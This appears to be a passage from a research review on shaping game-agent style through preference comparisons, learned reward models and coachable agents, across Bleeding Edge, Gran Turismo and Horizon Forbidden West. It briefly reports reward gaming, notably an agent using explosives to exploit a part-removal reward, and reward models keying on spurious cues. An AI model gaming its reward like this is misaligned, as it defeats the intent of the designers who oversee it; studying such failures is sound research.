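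In a further test, 25 people each answered six questions per task with each method. The team told them what to prefer, such as keeping the cup away from electronics, to provide a true reward for comparison. CRED's median correlation with this reward was 0.97 on the table task, compared with 0.75 and 0.51 for two other methods. On the delivery task it was 0.78, compared with 0.57 and 0.38. All these differences were statistically significant except the one between 0.97 and 0.75. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer.

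CRED's weakness for teaching speed is that it can separate speed from lean only if someone has listed lean as a feature. A reward model that learns from pixels has no such list, and might respond to a moving shadow or the pattern of the floor. None of the tests set speed against posture, although the landing task included speed of descent as a feature. A designer can still use the idea without CRED by animating a few clips in which lean changes but speed stays the same, and checking whether the reward model's score changes.

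### When looking fast is the goal

A game designer might object that players never see a character's speed in metres per second. If a giant moving at 5 m/s looks sluggish because of its size, and the designer wants it to look fast, then raters are right to call it slow. Correcting their ratings with the simulator's speed measurement would produce a giant that still looks sluggish.

Yu and colleagues' most convincing result with people supports this view. They asked for a humanoid that jumps "like a real human". Many of the trained agents lifted one leg and pushed off with the other, which would satisfy any formula based on height above the ground. A volunteer rejected these and chose a robot that seemed to be trying to jump with both legs, although it never left the floor. In later rounds, the humanoid learned to bend both legs and lower its body before jumping. Seventeen of 20 other people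 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback. All 20 saw the same two videos, so the vote is good evidence about that jump but weaker evidence about the method.

Human judgement is the right standard for speed when only appearance matters and the raters see what the players will see. The camera, character size and background should match the game, since each can change how fast a movement looks. The standard fails when something else depends on physical speed. For example, whether the player can outrun the giant depends on the giant's speed in metres per second, however fast it looks.

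Causal confusion can still occur when the designer accepts human judgement as the standard for speed. The agent may exaggerate something that accompanies looking fast but doesn't make it look fast. The designer can't detect this by measuring speed, and has to show the trained agent to people who did not rate the original clips.

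## Work in commercial video games

A designer at a game studio faces constraints that a researcher with a simulated robot does not. The character has to suit the game's story, the designer may not be able to program, and retraining an agent can take weeks. In *Acting with Style*, a short workshop paper from Microsoft Research, Aytemiz, Jacob and Devlin (2021) proposed a way to use reinforcement learning within these constraints.

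### What designers want from an agent

The paper's evidence about designers comes from a 2020 interview study of people who make commercial games. The main problems the study identified were too little expressive control over how agents behave and tools that don't suit the way designers work.

Designers need control over how characters behave because a character that acts out of place in the game world breaks the player's belief in it. They therefore tend to use hand-written rules, which are predictable but take a lot of tuning. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may find surprising and delightful behaviour, but nothing in its reward ensures that the behaviour fits the game's style. The designers who decide how a character should move are often not the engineers who program it, and Aytemiz and colleagues consider it unrealistic to expect designers to learn enough reinforcement learning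 to change the code.

One proposal is to divide the work between an engineer and a designer. The engineer first trains the agent to do its task with an ordinary reward. The designer then watches short clips and picks those that show more of the desired style. A reward model trained on these choices provides an extra reward for style. Since the agent can already do the task, the designer doesn't have to spend the first few hundred comparisons on characters that fall over.

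The two rewards then have to be balanced, because too much weight on style makes the agent neglect its task and too little makes no visible difference. A ratio such as "two parts style to one part task" also means nothing to a designer. The paper solves this with a scheduler. The designer sets a minimum level of task performance, and the program maximises the style reward without letting performance fall below that level. In the paper's example, a driver must finish a level in 30 seconds and otherwise drive as recklessly as possible. A designer could likewise require a walking character to reach a door in time and otherwise look as relaxed as possible.

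Aytemiz and colleagues built a prototype for a simplified two-dimensional navigation task but reported no measurements, so their paper proposes this approach without testing whether designers would work well with it.

### Bleeding Edge: from imitation to a chosen route

Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, also first trained a capable agent and then added preferences, this time in Bleeding Edge, a team fighting game released in 2020. At the start of a match, players appear at one of four points on a small island and run to one of three jumppads, which launch them onto the main island. The run takes about 10 seconds. Human players use all three jumppads, but the researchers wanted the agent to always use the one the researchers had chosen. The agent received only the screen image, ten times a second, and used the same buttons and sticks as a human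 player.

They first trained a network to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded play from 8,788 matches. In 1,000 test runs, this agent reached a jumppad 56% of the time, and a random agent never reached one. They then fine-tuned the network on 300 successful runs, 100 for each jumppad, which raised the success rate to 89%. An agent trained on the 300 runs alone failed about twice as often. If it missed a jumppad, it kept running into the wall behind, while the fine-tuned agent could turn round and try again.

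#### What 100 comparisons taught

The fine-tuned agent produced 2,400 recordings for comparison, 1,000 for training and 1,400 for testing. A script ranked them: first runs that reached the chosen jumppad, then runs that reached another one, then runs that reached none. Within each group, the script ranked shorter runs higher, so speed was part of the target.

After training on about 100 comparisons, the reward model ordered more than 90% of the test pairs correctly. Its input was the agent's internal representation of the screen. At every number of comparisons, it did better than a model that received a random summary of the pixels, so imitating players had evidently given the network features that were also useful for judging play.

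The program formed every possible pair from a set of recordings, so 100 comparisons involve only about 15 recordings. The largest set, 500,000 comparisons, came from all 1,000 recordings. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person would need less than an hour to give 100 answers. A person who sorted 15 recordings by repeated halving would need to make at most 45 comparisons, because the finished order implies the other answers.

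The accuracy also gives a rough idea of how much the model learned about time. If 30% of runs reached the chosen jumppad, 59% reached another and 11% reached none, about 44% of the pairs that the script could order differed only in duration. A model that ordered those pairs at random and all the others correctly would be right 78% of the time. To reach 90%, the model had to order at least three quarters of the duration pairs correctly.

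That doesn't mean the model could detect speed. A run is also shorter if it starts closer to the jumppad. The program also padded the end of every short recording with black frames, so the model could have estimated duration from the number of black frames. The final results measure how often the agent reached the chosen jumppad, not whether it learned to get there faster.

#### Why the right-hand jumppad was harder

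In the last stage, the agent played 9,600 more runs, which took about a day. The reward model gave each complete run a single score, and training made the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. This worked for the left jumppad with every reward model, including the one trained on 100 comparisons.

The right jumppad looks like a mirror image of the left, but after the same amount of training the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. Jelley and colleagues traced the problem to the agent's starting points. The fine-tuned agent's runs to the left jumppad had started fairly evenly from all four points, but only 1% of its successful runs to the right jumppad had started from the two points on the right-hand side. In half of all attempts, therefore, the agent almost never reached the right jumppad, so training had little rewarded behaviour to reinforce.

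To check this explanation, the researchers trained the earlier agent, which had only imitated general play and took more varied routes. It learned the two directions more evenly, but more slowly and with lower final success. Fine-tuning had made the agent more reliable but its routes less varied.

An extra step before the last stage solved the problem. The reward model scored the 1,000 training recordings, and the agent imitated the best 20%. The agent then produced the wanted behaviour often enough to learn from the reward, and ended up taking the right jumppad nearly every time. The same difficulty could arise with pace. If a character never walks slowly from some starting positions, it can't learn to do so there, even with a perfect reward model.

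The uneven mix of runs may also have distorted some reward models. Those that used random summaries of the pixels became less accurate at judging runs to the right as the number of comparisons grew, falling to about 20%, far below chance. Jelley and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right began. This would be another case of a reward model learning a cue that accompanies the goal.

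### The trajectory alignment coefficient

A designer who has a reward and a set of expert judgements can check one against the other before spending days on training. The trajectory alignment coefficient does this by counting pairs of clips:

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + T_r)(P + Q + T_e)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order under the reward and in the expert's judgement, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $T_r$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $T_e$ is the number tied only in the expert's judgement. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is twice the share of pairs in the same order, minus 1.

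Suppose four clips show a runner at 2, 3, 4 and 5 m/s, and an expert correctly picks the faster clip in all six pairs. A designer wants to know whether average step length would work as a reward for speed. The step lengths are 0.8, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.4 metres, so the reward ranks the 3 and 4 m/s clips in the wrong order and the other five pairs correctly. The coefficient is $(5 - 1)/6$, or 0.67. If the two middle clips both had a step length of 1.1 metres, there would be five matches and one tie, and the coefficient would be $5/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or 0.91.

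The coefficient depends only on order, so multiplying every step length by 100 would change neither result. The coefficient therefore can't show whether the reward for speed is large enough to compete with the agent's other rewards.

#### A test with people who write rewards

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested whether the coefficient helps people who write rewards. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights in a reward for a simulated lunar lander, trying to match one researcher's choices between pairs of clips. All of them could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, and six could also see the coefficient.

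Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five people without the coefficient. The six also reported about 30% less mental workload. The difference in landings was statistically significant, but the groups were tiny. Among the five, four people's agents never landed on the pad and the fifth person's almost always did.

The individual results also show how loosely the coefficient predicts success.

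| Who chose the weights | Coefficient | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator's built-in reward | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant who saw the coefficient | 0.62 | 100% |
| Participant who saw the coefficient | 0.73 | 17% |
| Participant who saw the coefficient | 0.81 | 99% |
| Participant who did not see it | 0.68 | 0% |

A reward can rank existing clips well and still train a poor agent, as happened with the robot arms in Tien and colleagues' experiments. The coefficient is more useful for rejecting bad rewards than for choosing between decent ones.

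#### Training on the coefficient

Participants tried an average of 44 sets of weights with the coefficient and 50 without it. To save that labour, the same researchers turned the coefficient into a loss that a program can minimise, called Soft-TAC:

$$L = 1 - \text{average of } y \tanh\big(\alpha (S_1 - S_2)\big)$$

Here $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the clips' total scores, $y$ is 1 if the expert chose clip 1 and −1 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap between the scores. The tanh function ranges from −1 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends, so an answer that strongly contradicts the model's scores adds at most 2 to the loss and hardly changes the weights. With the usual Bradley–Terry loss, the same answer would still change the weights substantially. The tanh loss therefore protects the model from careless raters, but it also means that a correct answer has little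 effect when the model scores the wrong clip much higher.

In tests with human answers, Soft-TAC was at best slightly better than the usual loss. A lander trained with Soft-TAC reached the pad in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for the usual loss, a difference that could be due to chance. For Hopper, the researchers converted human ratings collected by Kharyal and colleagues into pairs. Agents trained with either loss scored about 1,000 points, while agents trained on the true reward scored 2,540.

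### Gran Turismo: rewards written by a language model

Sony engineers built GT Sophy, an agent that can beat champion players at the realistic racing game Gran Turismo 7. Experts took a long time to design its reward. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tried to replace that work with a sentence asking for an agent that wins while following racing rules and showing good sportsmanship.

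Their system repeats the following steps four times:

1. A language model, GPT-4o, writes ten reward functions as code.
2. The alignment coefficient filters out the five that agree least with earlier comparisons.
3. The program trains an agent on each of the remaining five.
4. A vision-language model, GPT-4.1, compares all ten pairs of agents using video and driving data, and the Bradley–Terry model turns its answers into a ranking.
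5. One of the researchers watches the best agent and writes comments, which go into the next request to the language model.

They compute the coefficient from each recording's average reward per step instead of its total reward, because the recordings differ in length.

In all ten runs, the full procedure produced an agent that spent no more time touching other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. Three of the ten agents had a better average finishing position than GT Sophy. When a language model wrote the comments instead of the researcher, only three of ten agents met the limits on contact and off-track time, so the procedure's success depended heavily on a person's written feedback.

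#### Could the model judge the driving?

Ten people who knew the game then compared videos of the trained agents in pairs, without knowing which reward had produced each agent. Each person judged 20 to 30 pairs.

| Who was compared with the human judges | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Other human judges | 79% |
| Model with video and driving data | 74% |
| Model with driving data only | 71% |
| Model with video only | 63% |

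Ma and colleagues treat the 79% agreement between people as an upper limit for the model, but a model that judges more accurately than individual people could exceed it. If people's mistakes were independent, each person would be right about 88% of the time, and a perfect model would agree with them that often.

The model's agreement came mostly from the driving data and was much weaker with video alone. This result gives little reason to trust the model to judge which clip is faster when no speed measurement is available.

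The filter in the second step probably contributed little, because each run collected at most 40 comparisons. In a separate analysis, the coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing at predicting which reward would produce the better agent.

Ma and colleagues also asked for two unusual styles, racing in reverse as fast as possible and drifting as much as possible. The people who watched judged that one run was enough for each. They don't know how close the reversing car came to the fastest possible pace.

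### Gran Turismo: fast, aggressive and timid drivers

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used the same game to test whether comparisons could teach a driving style. For fast driving, the program recorded 56 laps by the game's built-in drivers, formed 1,429 pairs, and labelled every pair using lap times. It then learned only the weight on progress along the track and kept the rest of the reward fixed.

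| Source of the weight | Weight on progress | Coefficient | Average lap time | Incomplete laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | About 7 | 0.97 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Usual loss | 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Built-in reward | 1.0 | – | 276.0 s | 5.0 |

Drivers trained with Soft-TAC were 7 seconds a lap faster than those trained with the usual loss, although the two coefficients were almost identical. The difference in speed came from the size of the weight, which barely affects the coefficient. A small set of comparisons contradicted the rest, and these kept the weight from growing under the usual loss but had almost no effect under Soft-TAC.

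It's less clear that the comparisons determined how large the weight should be. They mostly show that more progress is better, which is consistent with any positive weight, and Soft-TAC's result varied from 3.9 to 8.2 between runs. An engineer who wanted a faster car could have tried a weight of 7 by hand. People watching clips could not easily have supplied the labels either, because seven seconds a lap is a difference of about 2.6% in average speed, far below what observers could detect in the dot experiments.

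#### Styles that experts judged from video

For aggressive and timid driving, experts watched 79 recorded races, grouped by car, and ranked the races in each group from most aggressive to most timid without seeing any figures. The rankings gave 118 pairs of races, from which the program learned two weights, a bonus for overtaking and a penalty for collisions.

| Agent | Collisions | Times off track | Overtaking attempts | Final position (0 is first, 19 last) |
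|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC, aggressive | 24.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Built-in reward, most aggressive versions | 9.3 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| Built-in reward, most timid versions | 4.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 17.0 |
| Soft-TAC, timid | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.3 | 18.2 |

The built-in reward appears twice because the researchers saved many versions of each agent during training and reported the ones that best fitted the style they wanted. That choice alone doubled the number of collisions for the agent trained with the built-in reward. The difference between 24 collisions and 1 is far larger than a doubling, so the learned rewards changed how the agents drove.

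The timid reward had a coefficient of about −0.27, so it contradicted the experts on most pairs. This may be partly because the program kept both weights at zero or above, which prevented the reward from penalising overtaking. The agent still drove timidly. Together with the lunar lander results, this shows that the coefficient can underestimate or overestimate how well a reward will produce the intended behaviour.

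### Coachable agents: style as a written request

The 79 races came from an agent that could already change its style on request. Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues (2026), in *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay*, describe how to train one. Their method uses no comparisons. Engineers write a reward term for each style, and the agent's total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \theta_1 r_1 + \theta_2 r_2 + \dots$$

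Each $\theta$ represents how much the user wants a style, and a negative value discourages that style. The agent receives these values as part of its input. The program draws new values for every attempt during training, so a single agent learns to act on many different requests.

Some requests specify a target value instead of a weight. A simulated humanoid accepts a step length between 0.3 and 0.65 metres and one of three arm poses, and meets each request about 95% of the time. The same distinction separates "at a given speed" from "as fast as possible". Users who ask for a 0.5-metre step know what to expect, but they would have to try a weight to see its effect.

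#### Style scores and win rates

The largest test was in Horizon Forbidden West, an adventure game whose heroine fights animal-like machines. Engineers wrote 18 style terms for particular weapons, traps, elements such as fire and shock, and the removal of machine parts. The style score is the share of damage the agent dealt in the requested way or, for the part-removal styles, the share of those parts it removed. Capobianco and colleagues also trained specialist agents, each on one style.

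| Requested style | Style score, one agent for all | Style score, specialist | Win rate, one agent for all | Win rate, specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close combat | 0.90 | 0.92 | 83% | 86% |
| Traps | 0.98 | 0.99 | 92% | 95% |
| Icestorm Boltblaster (a weapon) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 88% | 91% |
| Shock damage | 0.41 | 0.56 | 99% | 71% |
| Removing canisters | 0.37 | 0.34 | 96% | 65% |

The agent that learned every style performed nearly as well as the specialists, and it won far more fights than they did on the last two styles, perhaps because practising other styles taught it skills that the specialists never learned. When the requested weapon changed, it responded in 0.7 seconds on average. Against three kinds of machine that it had never fought, it won 88–95% of the time and kept its style scores above 0.7.

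Changing an agent's style reduced its performance. As the weight on close combat rose, the win rate fell from nearly 100% to about 40%. In Gran Turismo, an agent that saved tyres or fuel could go up to 60% longer before a pit stop but lost 2–3 seconds a lap. Users can choose their own trade-off between style and performance after training, which comes close to the control that Aytemiz and colleagues wanted from their scheduler.

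As in PEBBLE, the program rescores old experience. It scores each recorded step again under four other style requests, so the agent also learns from each fight about styles it was not asked to use at the time. Without this rescoring, both win rate and style score dropped substantially.

#### Writing formulas or comparing clips

For a style such as "use this weapon", writing a reward formula takes far less work than collecting human comparisons. The game already records what caused each point of damage, and a few lines of code can turn that record into a reward. If each style took the 92 minutes estimated earlier for one speed setting, rating clips for 18 styles would take about 28 hours.

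The case for human comparisons is stronger for movement. To teach step length, the engineers needed more than a target. They limited how much each foot could contribute to a stride, because the agent would otherwise vibrate along. They also limited how far the knees could bend, penalised the agent for failing to alternate its feet, and had to give it extra information about its feet and knees. A rater would reject a vibrating walk at a glance, even if nobody had foreseen it.

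Hand-written reward terms also have loopholes. The agent was rewarded for removing a part whether it detached the part or destroyed it, so it used explosives, which often removed several parts at once. Capobianco and colleagues call this strategy crude. A designer who watched the clips could have objected, but changing the reward formula requires an engineer and about three more days of training.

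### Measuring play style and human-likeness

These studies measure style mainly by counting events such as collisions and overtakes, calculating shares such as the proportion of damage done with one weapon, or comparing a physical quantity such as step length with its target. A program can do all three from recorded game data.

Such measures reveal differences that speed does not. In the race results above, the aggressive Soft-TAC agent and the more aggressive versions of the built-in agent attempted the same number of overtakes and finished within one place of each other, but one had more than twice as many collisions as the other. For a walking character, the equivalent might be the number of stumbles or sudden stops at the same average speed.

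Collision results depend on how collisions are measured. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* counted a collision only when one car closed on another above a set speed, while Ma and colleagues measured the total time in contact. A car that stays in light contact with a rival for five seconds might therefore do badly on the second measure without registering a collision on the first.

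It is harder to measure how human an agent's play is. One approach compares the spread of its choices with that of real players. The first Bleeding Edge agent favoured the middle jumppad, as people do, and sometimes took indirect routes. The final agent took one jumppad nearly every time. Each of its runs could pass for a person's, but no group of players behaves so uniformly. The same test works for speed. If players walk at 1.2 to 2.4 m/s and average 1.8, characters that all walk at exactly 1.8 match the average but still look mechanical.

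A realistic spread of speeds doesn't make any single movement look natural, though. For that, the studies in earlier sections had to ask people.

### How far designers were involved

| Study | What shaped the agent's style | What people judged |
|---|---|---|
| Aytemiz and colleagues | A designer's choices between clips, in a prototype | No results reported |
| Jelley and colleagues | A script's preferences | Nothing |
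| Ma and colleagues | A vision-language model's comparisons and one researcher's comments | Pairs of agents, to check the model |
| *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, fast driving | Lap times | Nothing |
| *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, aggressive and timid driving | Experts' rankings of videos | The races used for training |
| Capobianco and colleagues | Reward terms written by engineers | Nothing |

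Only the aggressive and timid drivers learned a style from human comparisons in a commercial game. The experts judged the driving from video alone, as a designer would, and 118 pairs were enough to change it visibly. But their rankings set only two weights, on features engineers had already chosen and programmed. The researchers then counted collisions and overtakes but did not ask the experts whether the new drivers matched what they had in mind.

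The studies provide more evidence on whether the technology is fast enough for a designer's daily work. The last stage in Bleeding Edge took about a day for each new preference. In Ma and colleagues' system, each round of shortened training would take about two days, judging by the ten days that GT Sophy needs, so a designer could comment only a few times a week. Coachable agents respond within a second, but only to styles that an engineer has defined in advance.

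A studio could combine the two approaches by using a property score, learned from a designer's comparisons, as one term in a coachable agent's reward. The designer could then define "relaxed" by choosing clips and adjust it while the game runs. The agent would have plenty of time to find flaws in the learned score during three days of training, so the designer would need to keep comparing new clips while it trained, as the raters in the Atari experiments did.
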